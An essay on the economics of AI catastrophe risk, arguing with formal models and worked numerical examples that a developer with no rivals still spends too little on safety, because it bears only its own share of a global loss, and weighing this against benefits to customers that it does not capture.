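# The gap between a sole AI developer's own catastrophe cost and the global cost

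## Why a developer without rivals may still choose too little safety

Most economic writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is about competition. Companies or states that want to be first each fear that a rival will overtake them if they stop to test, so they all take more risk than any of them would like. The case of a sole developer is less studied. A sole developer is a firm, state or joint project that is developing advanced AI and has no competitor close enough to affect its choices. It can take as long as it wants, but it may still take too little time, because a disaster could harm billions of people and the developer would bear only its own part of that harm. The cost gap is the difference between what the developer would lose and what everyone would lose.

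Suppose that a company has finished training a very capable AI system and is about to put it on sale. The nearest competitor is five years behind. The company's engineers put the chance that the system will cause a catastrophe at 2 percent, and they believe that another year of testing would bring it down to 1 percent. The year would cost $20 billion in salaries, computing power and postponed sales. If the catastrophe happens, the company is finished and its owners lose the $1 trillion that it is worth. All the losses in the world together, the company's included, come to $100 trillion. (The figures are imaginary.)

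A catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion, so lowering the risk by one percentage point saves it an expected $10 billion. The test costs $20 billion, so the company launches without it. Counting everyone's losses, the same reduction in risk is worth $1 trillion, fifty times the price of the test. The company makes this choice even though it is in no hurry and has the odds right. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting a year for a useful product, which is also a cost the company doesn't bear.

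### The terms

A catastrophe is an event, caused by the AI system, that does vast and largely irreversible damage, such as people losing control of the system or somebody using it to start a pandemic. A developer can make one less likely through safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power that go into making the system less dangerous, or through delay, which costs it whatever it would have earned in the meantime. Delay helps only if somebody learns something while waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies in a period of very fast progress. In that model, if safety research taught the companies nothing, each extra month would only add a month of exposure to a dangerous system, and no company would have a reason to slow down. The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains after the developer has chosen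 its safety spending and delay.

The private loss, L, is what the developer loses if the catastrophe happens. For a company, that means its future profits and any damages a court could make it pay. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in, keeps L from growing with the size of the disaster. For a state, L includes harm to its own citizens, so it is usually much larger, but it still excludes harm to foreigners. The global loss, D, is what everyone now alive loses, including the developer; counting future generations makes D larger still. The cost gap is D − L or, where a ratio is more convenient, D/L. In the example, the difference is $99 trillion and the ratio is 100.

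Economists call the part of D that falls on others an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated for it. The usual standard for judging whether a residual risk is too high is the choice of a global planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts all gains and losses, whoever they fall on. A developer chooses too little safety if it chooses less than the planner would.

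### Telling the cost gap from other causes

A developer can choose less safety than the planner would for reasons unrelated to the cost gap. The remedy depends on the cause, so it is useful to be able to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Would the shortfall disappear if... |
|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | The developer leaves other people's losses out of its sum | ...the developer had to bear every loss itself? |
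| Race distortion | The developer cuts safety for fear that a rival will overtake it | ...every rival vanished? |
| Mistaken belief | The developer thinks a catastrophe less likely than it is | ...the developer knew the true probability? |
| Agency problem | The managers who decide do not serve the owners | ...the owners took the decision themselves? |

Only the first of these changes would make the company in the example run its test. The company already has no rivals and knows the odds, and its owners would make the same calculation and launch too.

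Mistaken beliefs and agency problems can also lead to either too much safety or too little, whereas the cost gap by itself pushes only towards too little. A developer that overestimates the danger will spend too much on safety. A chief executive whose bonus depends on a launch this year will skip tests that the shareholders would gladly pay for. But one who would be blamed for a disaster and gets little of the profit may be more careful than the shareholders want.

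The tests are clear in theory but harder to apply to a real company. Finding out how dangerous a system is costs money, and a developer with a small L has little reason to pay for it. The developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that the risk is low, partly because of the cost gap. If an outsider told it the true probability, the developer would correct its belief but still weigh that probability against only its own loss.

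### What removing rivals would fix

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give a formal argument that fewer rivals mean less risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond the human level. Each firm in their model splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in "doom", as the paper calls it. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, which raises total speed and therefore the risk of doom.

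Doom harms everyone, whichever firm causes it, as UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach, explains in its account of the paper. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they therefore keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative for them. Staying out doesn't protect a firm from doom caused by another firm, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

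A sole developer is free of that trap, because if it declines to build AGI, nobody else will build it instead. But a profit-maximising company will decline only if AGI is a bad bet for the company itself. It will go ahead with a project worth $50 billion to the company even if the project is worth minus $1 trillion to the world.

Bueno de Mesquita told the school that one of the questions behind the research was "Should there be one firm?" Consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer, and the conclusions do not amount to a general case for monopoly. Where there are few firms, giving each of them more resources may make development safer, because they can then pursue safety alongside new capabilities. These comparisons between market structures are good evidence, within the model, for expecting less risk from fewer firms, but they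 cannot show whether a sole firm would be careful enough by the planner's standard.

Gan puts numbers on the step from racing to not racing. A lab in Gan's model accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the danger added up over the whole period, by some minimum amount. Gan calls that amount the lab's hurdle. With N labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of receiving profits a month later), π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry. The second term is the contest for the prize. Three labs, with Gan's values, have a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest supplies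 7.5. If a common rule binds all three, the hurdle drops to r alone, which is 0.25 percent. Gan derives the formula for two or more labs, but putting N = 1 into it gives r as well: the contest term vanishes, and a lone lab bears all of the danger to the industry, being the whole industry.

In the baseline scenario, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. Gan offers these figures as an illustration, and the 75 percent is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If these figures are roughly right, ending a race should greatly reduce the risk. Competition also does damage of its own in other models. In an earlier one by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from there being at least two competitors. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci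 (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivals can deploy too early even where their joint interest matches society's.

### What would remain

Six percent is the risk that suits the labs. Gan points out that the common rule is not a social optimum, since the sum behind it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. The term "hazard externality" can mislead here. Gan uses it for the danger that one lab's speed creates for the other labs, which disappears when only one lab is left. The danger to people who own no lab is a different externality, and a single merged lab would still not count their losses.

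*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives a stopping rule for a monopolist that has the same omission. Each further step in development raises the firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends them for good. The monopolist continues until the percentage gain in profit from another step is no greater than the chance that the step causes the disaster. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 2 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the monopolist continues; once the gain falls to 1 percent, it stops. Two rivals who can see each other's moves never stop before this point and may go well past it, so removing one of them at best returns development to the monopolist's stopping point. Because the rule counts only profits, a monopolist that follows it stops at the same point whether the disaster would bankrupt one industry or kill everybody.

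In a later paper about two firms, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) again assume that disaster affects the firms only by ending their profits. They remark that restraint would be easier to support if firms took any of the social losses into account. The same reasoning applies to a single firm, because a larger loss from disaster favours caution however many firms there are. These models are not evidence about how real developers behave, because they assume that a firm counts only its own profits, and the cost gap follows from that assumption. A founder who cares about strangers would have a smaller gap than the models give, and how much smaller is an empirical question.

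Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a milder version of the problem in ordinary commerce. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, it damages the agency's reputation but not the supplier's. The supplier gains from a safer model only through the fees it negotiates with each agency, so others keep part of the value of any improvement. It may therefore invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, even though it has no rival of its own. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The problem would, if anything, be worse for catastrophes, because a travel agency can pay its supplier for a safer model, whereas most victims of a global disaster would have no contract with the developer and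 no way to pay it for more testing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI for policymakers, treats the gap as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties. If somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. The report lists pressure from competitors separately, as a further reason for cutting corners. It also notes that misaligned incentives persist even when evidence is available, so better knowledge of the risks would not fully solve the problem. The image example differs from a catastrophe because the maker of an image generator can prosper while the victims suffer, whereas few developers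 would come through a worldwide disaster unharmed, so L is well above zero for most of them.

Expert opinion gives some support to the same conclusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, a series of questionnaires meant to bring a panel towards consensus. The panel found vulnerability spread across users, other affected people and nearly every sector. The public is also the most exposed party in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, but there mandatory standards, enforcement and liability compensate for the gap between those who control the danger and those who would suffer from it. For AI, such arrangements are new or missing. The study applies the economic term moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others bear the cost, to developers who push harm onto others and also face competitive pressure against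 precaution. The panel's answers therefore cannot show how much of the problem would remain without that pressure.

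## How much less safety the developer chooses

The company in the earlier example could only run one test or skip it. In practice, a developer chooses how much to spend on safety, and each extra billion usually adds less safety than the one before because engineers fix the easiest problems first. To see how the cost gap affects that choice, we ignore the gains from AI and assume that the company will launch its system in any case. It chooses only x, the amount it spends on safety before launch. The global loss D again covers only people now alive.

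### The choice of safety spending

Let p(x) be the probability of catastrophe once the developer has spent x. It pays x for certain and expects to lose p(x)L, so it looks for the x that makes

x + p(x)L

as small as possible. The planner minimises x + p(x)D. To get numbers out of these sums we need a formula for p(x), and a convenient one is

p(x) = p0·e^(−kx)

where p0 is the risk if the developer spends nothing and k measures how much a given sum achieves. With this formula every extra billion removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If k is 0.1 per $1 billion, that fraction is just under a tenth, and the risk halves with every $7 billion.

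Another billion therefore removes about a tenth of the remaining expected loss. It is worth paying for as long as that loss is above $10 billion, or 1/k in general. The developer stops when its own expected loss has come down to 1/k, and the planner stops when everyone's has. The risks they leave are

1/(kL) for the developer and 1/(kD) for the planner,

so the developer leaves D/L times as much risk. Solving for x gives spending of (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L) and (1/k)·ln(k·p0·D), where ln is the natural logarithm. The difference between them is (1/k)·ln(D/L). Logarithms grow slowly, so a huge gap in losses produces a much smaller gap in spending.

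Take the same losses as before, $1 trillion for the company and $100 trillion for everyone, and let the risk start at 10 percent.

| | Developer's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $23 billion | $69 billion |
| Risk that remains | 1% | 0.01% |
| Developer's expected loss | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Everyone's expected loss | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| Spending plus everyone's expected loss | $1,023 billion | $79 billion |

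With these figures, each $23 billion spent on safety cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level. The developer spends $23 billion, while the planner spends $69 billion. The planner's extra $46 billion reduces the world's expected losses by $990 billion, but less than $10 billion of that reduction goes to the developer, so the developer would be about $36 billion worse off if it spent this much too.

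A safety budget is thus a poor guide to the remaining risk. The developer spends a third of the ideal amount but leaves a hundred times the ideal risk. The remaining risk also doesn't depend on the starting risk, p0. If the starting risk turns out to be 20 percent, twice what everyone thought, the developer raises its safety spending to $30 billion and still leaves a 1 percent risk.

### When the developer spends nothing

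If k·p0·L is 1 or less, the first dollar spent on safety reduces the developer's expected loss by at most a dollar, so the developer spends nothing. In the example, this happens when L is $100 billion or less. A start-up worth $50 billion would launch with the full 10 percent risk and leave the world with an expected loss of $10 trillion. The planner would still spend $69 billion on safety.

D/L is 2,000 for that start-up, but the start-up leaves only 1,000 times as much risk as the planner, because the risk cannot go above its starting value. At that limit, small changes in L have no effect, so the start-up could grow from $50 billion to $90 billion without spending more on safety.

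A low starting risk can have the same effect. If p0 is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the $1 trillion company spends nothing, while the planner spends $46 billion. A private developer may therefore make no effort to prevent less likely catastrophes, even where a great deal of effort would be worthwhile.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The decision-maker in the model is a typical citizen who cares only about their own life and bears the whole of that loss, so there is no cost gap. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of them. In most of those, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A developer that counted only part of the loss would arrive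 at zero more often. Jones notes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities", which the model leaves out.

### What depends on the formula

The direction of the result doesn't depend on the exponential formula at all. Call the developer's choice x₁ and the planner's x₂. Each is the best available by the standard of whoever chose it, so

x₁ + p(x₁)L ≤ x₂ + p(x₂)L
x₂ + p(x₂)D ≤ x₁ + p(x₁)D

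Adding the two inequalities cancels the spending terms and leaves (D − L)(p(x₁) − p(x₂)) ≥ 0. Since D is larger than L, the developer leaves at least as much risk as the planner would. If more spending always means less risk, the developer also spends no more than the planner.

The next table shows the size of the shortfall. In each row, the risk starts at 10 percent, the losses are the same as in the example, and k is still 0.1 where it applies.

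| How spending lowers the risk | Developer | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as above | $23 billion, 1% left | $69 billion, 0.01% left |
| Exponentially, down to a floor of 1% | $22 billion, 2% left | $68 billion, 1.01% left |
| More and more slowly: p0/(1 + kx) | $22 billion, 3.2% left | $306 billion, 0.32% left |
| One measure, costing $20 billion, removes it all | $20 billion, none left | $20 billion, none left |

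Jones uses the exponential formula but adds a floor, assuming in the main case that half the risk will remain however much anyone spends. With a floor of 1 percent, the developer's risk is about twice the planner's instead of a hundred times, but the difference between the two risks is still 0.99 percentage points, at an expected cost to the world of $990 billion.

If each additional billion dollars removes a smaller fraction of the remaining risk than the one before, the ratio of the risks falls to 10, the square root of D/L, and the spending gap grows to about $285 billion. The conclusion that the planner's level of safety would cost only a little more therefore depends on the exponential formula.

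The cost gap causes no shortfall in the last row because the fix is cheap and complete. The measure costs $20 billion and removes the whole risk, which saves the developer an expected $100 billion, so the developer buys it out of self-interest. The developer would refuse only if the price rose above $100 billion, whereas the planner would pay up to $10 trillion.

Nobody has measured which formula fits advanced AI. In Jones's simulations, spending a whole year's GDP eliminates anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk. But we can set an upper limit on what a developer would spend without knowing k. In 2002 work on computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their rule to organisations that use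 AI agents and calls spending above the limit over-insuring. The limit also holds for the exponential formula. Our company expects to lose $100 billion if it does nothing, so it would never want to spend more than about $37 billion, however effective the spending was. The planner's $69 billion is over-insurance by the company's limit, but the limit rises to $3.7 trillion when everyone's losses are counted.

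### Whether to launch at all

A developer can also avoid a catastrophe by not launching. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out when a developer would choose not to launch. In the model, two states race to build AGI. Launching costs I, and with probability π the AGI is safe and worth V to the state that launches first. In the simplest version, the other state gets nothing. The probability of failure, 1 − π, falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research, just as p fell with money.

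If the AGI fails, both states lose the same amount. Tan calls that amount D, but since it is the loss of one party, it is L in the terms used here, and the global loss is 2L. The expected payoff from launching is

πV − (1 − π)L − I

which is positive when V is above

(I + (1 − π)L)/π.

Tan calls this the survival threshold. The planner adds both states' payoffs and so counts the loss twice, which raises the threshold to (I + (1 − π)·2L)/π. A state that fully counts its own loss will therefore still launch some AGIs that the planner would hold back.

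Tan's formal model has two parties with equal losses and leaves other cases to later work, so applying it to n parties is an extension. If n parties each lose L, the planner's threshold contains nL instead of 2L. The sum still works if the losses are unequal or fall on parties outside the race. In general, the planner's threshold is (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose that launching costs $100 billion and that the chance of failure is 10 percent. With L at $1 trillion, a state deciding only for itself launches if the AGI is worth more than $222 billion to it. A planner for the two states requires $333 billion, and with a hundred equal parties, which makes D $100 trillion, the figure is $11.2 trillion. An AGI worth $500 billion would bring the developer an expected profit of $250 billion and the world an expected loss of $9.65 trillion. (Benefits to others would lower the planner's threshold.)

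### Why a rival takes the loss out of the decision

While the race is close, neither state in Tan's model uses the survival threshold. A state that holds back expects its rival to launch instead, and a failure would then hurt it just as much. Its payoff from holding back is −(1 − π)L. Launching first is better if

πV − (1 − π)L − I > −(1 − π)L

and here the expected loss is the same on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is V > I/π, or $111 billion with the figures above. A catastrophe a hundred times as bad would leave this number unchanged.

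If an AGI is worth $150 billion, the state that launches it can expect to lose $65 billion, but it can expect to lose $100 billion if it lets the rival go first, so it launches. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from $111 billion to $222 billion, the "suicide region". The region widens as L grows, because a larger L raises the survival threshold without changing the racing threshold.

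Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the cost of a war still counts against starting one. A sole developer that holds back is also safe, so it compares the payoff from launching with zero. The expected loss then affects its decision again, but only as (1 − π)L. The developer would turn down the $150 billion AGI and launch the $500 billion one. Similarly, Tan argues that a leader that can verify through monitoring that its rival will be unable to launch for a long time has an effective monopoly and goes back to weighing its own costs and benefits.

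In Tan's world of two states, removing the rival raises the threshold, the value an AGI must have before somebody launches it, from $111 billion to $222 billion. That is halfway to the planner's threshold of $333 billion. If the global loss is $100 trillion, removing the rival moves the threshold 1 percent of the way to the planner's. The fraction is always L/D. Because it describes the threshold and not the probability of catastrophe, it doesn't contradict the large fall in that probability that Gan finds when a race ends.

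But the cancellation holds only if the rival will launch whatever the other state does and is just as likely to fail. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states can still choose whether to race, and there a high enough cost of failure makes mutual restraint stable. The size of the disaster may therefore affect decisions early on and cancel out only near the end.

Another limit is that the survival threshold compares launching now with never launching, whereas a sole developer can also wait. Tan leaves the best timing to future research, but for one developer it follows from the same formulas. Let λ be the rate at which research reduces the risk and r the rate at which the developer discounts later payoffs. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

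r(V − I) / ((λ + r)(V + L)).

The planner's formula has D where the developer's has L, so the developer accepts (V + D)/(V + L) times as much risk. For the $500 billion AGI, that is 67 times. If λ is 0.5 a year and r is 5 percent, the developer launches after about seven years with a risk of 2.4 percent, and the planner after about sixteen years with a risk of 0.04 percent. The developer would break even at a risk of 27 percent, so waiting makes its launch much safer. But waiting lowers the planner's risk by the same factor, so the ratio between their risks stays the same.

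### How widely and how soon to use the technology

In the model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, not just whether to launch it, and how much to spend on protecting itself against attacks. If other people lose e times as much as the firm, the planner solves the firm's problem with the loss multiplied by 1 + e, which is D/L. For example, with capability set at 2, the loss parameter at 0.5 and the remaining parameter at zero, the firm deploys one unit of AI. The planner deploys 0.17 units if others lose as much as the firm, and none if they lose twice as much.

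*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the speed of adoption across a whole economy. Each sector has one firm, which decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without bad news makes a disaster less likely, so waiting has some benefit. Adoption is best when it starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

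If the disaster happens, each sector that uses the technology damages society, and the sector's firm bears only part of that damage. The firm decides when to switch to the technology by the same rule as the planner, except that it counts only the damage it bears. It therefore switches too early. No firm in the model worries about being overtaken, so the whole error comes from the gap between the damage the firm bears and the damage to society.

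In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, the damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot go back to the old technology. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the planner takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the planner takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman then let each firm bear only the square root of the damage, so the firm in the worst sector bears about 2.2 out of 5. Under their formula, full adoption then takes about 30 years in the first case and 40 in the second. It comes more than a decade earlier even though the damage to society is at most a little over twice what the firm bears.

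Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use AI when they should be among the last. Spending a uniform amount of extra time on safety would not correct this order.

In this model, wider use makes a disaster larger but not more likely, whereas in the spending calculation the size of the loss was fixed and only its probability could change. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that in practice early use could add to the risk or help people learn about it, so it is hard to say which way their simplification biases the result.

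### Firms that lose only their profits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time and would lose only their profits in a disaster. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Above it they face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

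When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep each other at the threshold, and they race. When it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

The danger restrains a race here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm that slows down may find that its rival slows down too. In Tan's model, the states have reached the point where the rival will launch whatever a state does. Whether a shared loss affects the decision therefore depends on how the rival would respond, not just on whether there is a rival.

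Fudenberg and Koh do not solve the case of a single firm, but a solution follows from their profit formula if the rival stands still and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Going at full speed instead of at the threshold's speed adds (1 − g)α to the growth rate of profits, so a lone firm holds back only if the hazard is at least that high. In the example, this cutoff is 1, so a lone firm goes ahead at a hazard of 0.7, where two rivals might have kept each other at the threshold. The rivals have less to gain from taking the risk because firms that advance together reduce each other's gains. This is an exception to the usual finding that fewer firms mean less danger, but it is limited because two rivals might equally race at a hazard of 0.7.

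If the discount rate is 3, as in the example, and the global loss is a hundred times the profits the firm stands to lose, the lone firm would go ahead at any hazard up to 1. A planner with the same gains as the firm would hold back at any hazard above about 0.005.

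## Benefits the developer does not capture

When the company in the first example skipped its year of testing, it saved $20 billion, and its customers got a useful product a year sooner. Much of a product's value goes to its users rather than the seller. The test would have cut the world's expected losses by $1 trillion, so it was worth doing unless customers stood to lose more than $980 billion by waiting. A loss that large would be absurd for a chatbot but might be plausible for a system that could do most of the world's office work. Ignoring other people's losses makes a developer more willing to launch, but such a developer also ignores their gains, which makes it less willing.

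The developer's private gain, B, is its profit from a safe system. The benefit spillover, C, is what others gain from the system without paying the developer for it. The sums again cover only people now alive.

### A monopolist with something to gain

Choi and colleagues begin their study of competition with a firm that has no rival. The firm has a finished AI system, but nobody knows whether it is safe, and p is the probability that it is unsafe. A safe system earns the firm B and gives its customers C. An unsafe system always causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm releases it, which costs the firm L and society D. L excludes the profit the firm fails to make, so nothing is counted twice. The model measures everything in units of the firm's profit, so B is 1, and a C of 9 means that customers gain nine times as much as the firm.

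If there is only one period and no chance to test, the firm expects (1 − p) − pL from a release. That is positive when p is below

1/(1 + L).

The planner expects (1 − p)(1 + C) − pD, so its limit is

(1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

Suppose that C is 9 and L is 2. The firm releases the system whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 33 percent, regardless of the harm to other people. If D is 200, the planner's limit is about 5 percent, so the firm accepts far too much risk. If D is 20, the planner's limit is also 33 percent, and the firm makes the right decision. If D is 10, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, so the firm holds back some systems that would benefit the world.

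In the full model there are two periods, and the firm can spend the first one testing. The test never condemns a safe system, but it catches an unsafe one only with probability β. The firm scraps a system that fails and may release one that passes. Releasing without a test brings in profit in both periods if the system is safe. It also shows for certain whether the system is safe, and the model assumes that the firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period and prevent any further damage. With δ as the weight of the second period relative to the first, the two options are worth

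(1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL for releasing at once and
δ[(1 − p) − p(1 − β)L] for testing first.

Comparing them with each other and with zero gives the firm two limits on p. The firm releases at once if p is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L), never releases if p is above 1/(1 + (1 − β)L), and tests first if p is in between. The planner's limits are the same but with D/(1 + C) in place of L. If the test catches four in five unsafe systems and the two periods count equally, the limits are as follows.

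| | Release at once | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | below 38% | 38% to 71% | above 71% |
| Planner, D = 200 | below 6% | 6% to 20% | above 20% |
| Planner, D = 20 | below 38% | 38% to 71% | above 71% |
| Planner, D = 10 | below 56% | 56% to 83% | above 83% |

With D at 200 and a risk of 10 percent, the firm releases the system immediately, while the planner would test it first. At 30 percent, the firm still releases it immediately, but the planner would not release it even if it passed the test.

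A test can also be too weak to be worth the wait. This happens when β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half in the example, and the choice is then between releasing at once and never releasing. The cutoff does not depend on gains or losses, so the firm and the planner agree about which tests are too weak.

The assumption that the firm can withdraw a dangerous system matters more. It lets a release work partly as an experiment, which raises the limit for releasing at once from 33 percent in the one-period case to 38 percent here. Choi and colleagues note that the experiment has no value if the release is irreversible. In the example, the firm's limit would then fall to 22 percent, and so would the planner's if D is 20. This lower limit seems more realistic for an AI system that escapes human control.

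### When the two omissions cancel

The firm is too hasty if D/L is greater than 1 + C, too cautious if D/L is smaller, and right if the two are equal (Proposition 3 of the paper). This holds for every limit in the model, because each limit depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, which is L for the firm and D/(1 + C) for the planner. If these ratios are equal, the firm and the planner behave alike no matter how good the test is or how patient they are.

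Equivalently, the firm releases too early if its share of the harm, L/D, is smaller than its share of the gain, B/(B + C). In the example, its share of the gain is 10 percent. Its share of the harm is 1 percent when D is 200, 10 percent when D is 20 and 20 percent when D is 10.

A cost gap is therefore not enough to show that a sole developer will launch too soon. A firm that had to bear all of the harm but kept only a tenth of the gain would launch too late. Economists found the same problem with polluting monopolists. A monopolist already produces too little because it keeps its price high, and making it pay for all of its pollution cuts production further. Asch and Seneca showed that this can leave society better or worse off. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* explains that the outcome depends on the size of the external cost relative to the monopolist's margin between price and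 cost.

The size of the disaster matters for AI in a similar way. A company's L has a ceiling, so D/L rises with the size of the disaster, while C does not depend on it. The same company may therefore be too cautious about a system that could cause an ordinary accident, for which it would pay in full, and reckless about one that could cause a catastrophe.

### Safety that costs time and safety that costs money

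In the monopoly model, the developer can be safer only by delaying the release or giving it up. Customers share the losses from either choice. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think-tank paper, recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release after the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. People who would have used Mythos for harmless work had to do without it.

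The offsetting also works when the developer can wait for as long as it likes. In the formula for the best launch date, with research reducing the risk at rate λ and a discount rate of r, a developer with no launch costs launches when the risk has fallen to

r/(λ + r) · B/(B + L)

and the planner, now counting the spillover as well, launches when it has fallen to

r/(λ + r) · (B + C)/(B + C + D).

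The firm and the planner launch at the same risk when D/L equals (B + C)/B, the same condition as before. If λ is 0.5 a year and r is 5 percent, the firm in the example launches at a risk of 3 percent. The planner launches at 0.4 percent if D is 200, at 3 percent if D is 20 and at 4.5 percent if D is 10. The two match when D is 20 because a year's delay costs the world ten times what it costs the firm, and the safety gained is then also worth ten times as much to the world.

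Money is different, because a safety budget comes out of the developer's pocket alone. Choi and colleagues leave investment in safety out of their model and recommend it as a subject for later work, so what follows is an extension and not a result of theirs. Suppose again that the launch date is fixed and the developer chooses only its safety spending, x, which leaves a risk of p(x). Its expected payoff is (1 − p(x))B − p(x)L − x, or

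B − p(x)(B + L) − x.

For society the sum is

B + C − p(x)(B + C + D) − x.

The cost, x, is the same in both lines. Removing the risk altogether would be worth B + L to the developer and B + C + D to society, per unit of risk removed. The customers' gains now add to the shortfall instead of offsetting anything, because a catastrophe would destroy them and the developer does not count them.

| Global loss, D | The firm's decision to release | Society's stake in safety spending | Society's stake divided by the firm's |
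|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Too hasty | 210 | 70 |
| 20 | Right | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | Too cautious | 20 | 7 |

The firm's own stake is 3 in every row. In the exponential spending model, the last column also gives the ratio of the firm's remaining risk to the planner's, as long as both spend something. A developer can therefore be too slow to release its system and also spend too little on making it safe. If it gets the release exactly right, society's stake is 1 + C times its own.

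Unless C is zero, no single value of L corrects both the firm's release decision and its spending decision. With D at 20, the firm releases at the right risk if L is 2 and spends the right amount if L is 29. But if it stood to lose 29, the firm would refuse to release at any risk above about 3 percent, while the planner would accept a risk of up to 33 percent.

Most real safety work takes both time and money. Suppose that a measure lowers the risk by Δ, costs m in money and delays the launch, at the price of a fraction d of the gains. The firm adopts it if

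Δ(B + L) > m + dB

and the planner if

Δ(B + C + D) > m + d(B + C).

When D is 20, every term in the planner's line is ten times the firm's except m, the monetary cost. The firm therefore judges a pure delay correctly, but it requires a measure that costs only money to be ten times as effective as the planner would require. If so, a sole developer's willingness to postpone a launch is weak evidence that it spends enough on research, security staff or monitoring.

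### How much innovators usually keep

How often a developer would be too cautious about launching depends on how large C is compared with B. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) gives the best-known estimate for the economy as a whole. It covers American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 and counts only profits above a normal return on investment. Profit margins widened only a little when productivity grew fast, whereas they would have widened markedly if innovators had kept most of the value of their inventions. Nordhaus concluded that innovators keep about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year, as patents lapse and rivals copy or improve on the idea. He estimated that over the life of an innovation, they keep 2.2 percent of its value to society. His other estimates run from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

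A developer that kept 2.2 percent of the benefits would launch too soon only if D/L were above 45. The company in the first example has a D/L of 100, so it would still launch too soon, even at either end of Nordhaus's range, where the break-even ratio is 30 or 77. If the catastrophe cost the world $40 trillion instead of $100 trillion, the company would be too cautious about launching by this measure, though it would still spend too little on safety. The estimate is rough. Nordhaus could not measure the 20 percent erosion from the same data and took it from studies of how long firms renew their patents.

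Owners of patented drugs capture a slightly larger share of the value they create. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the makers of HIV drugs kept 5 percent, which puts the break-even ratio at 20. *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Health Care Technology Assessment Procedures* found that studies of more than 200 other drugs also imply a low share.

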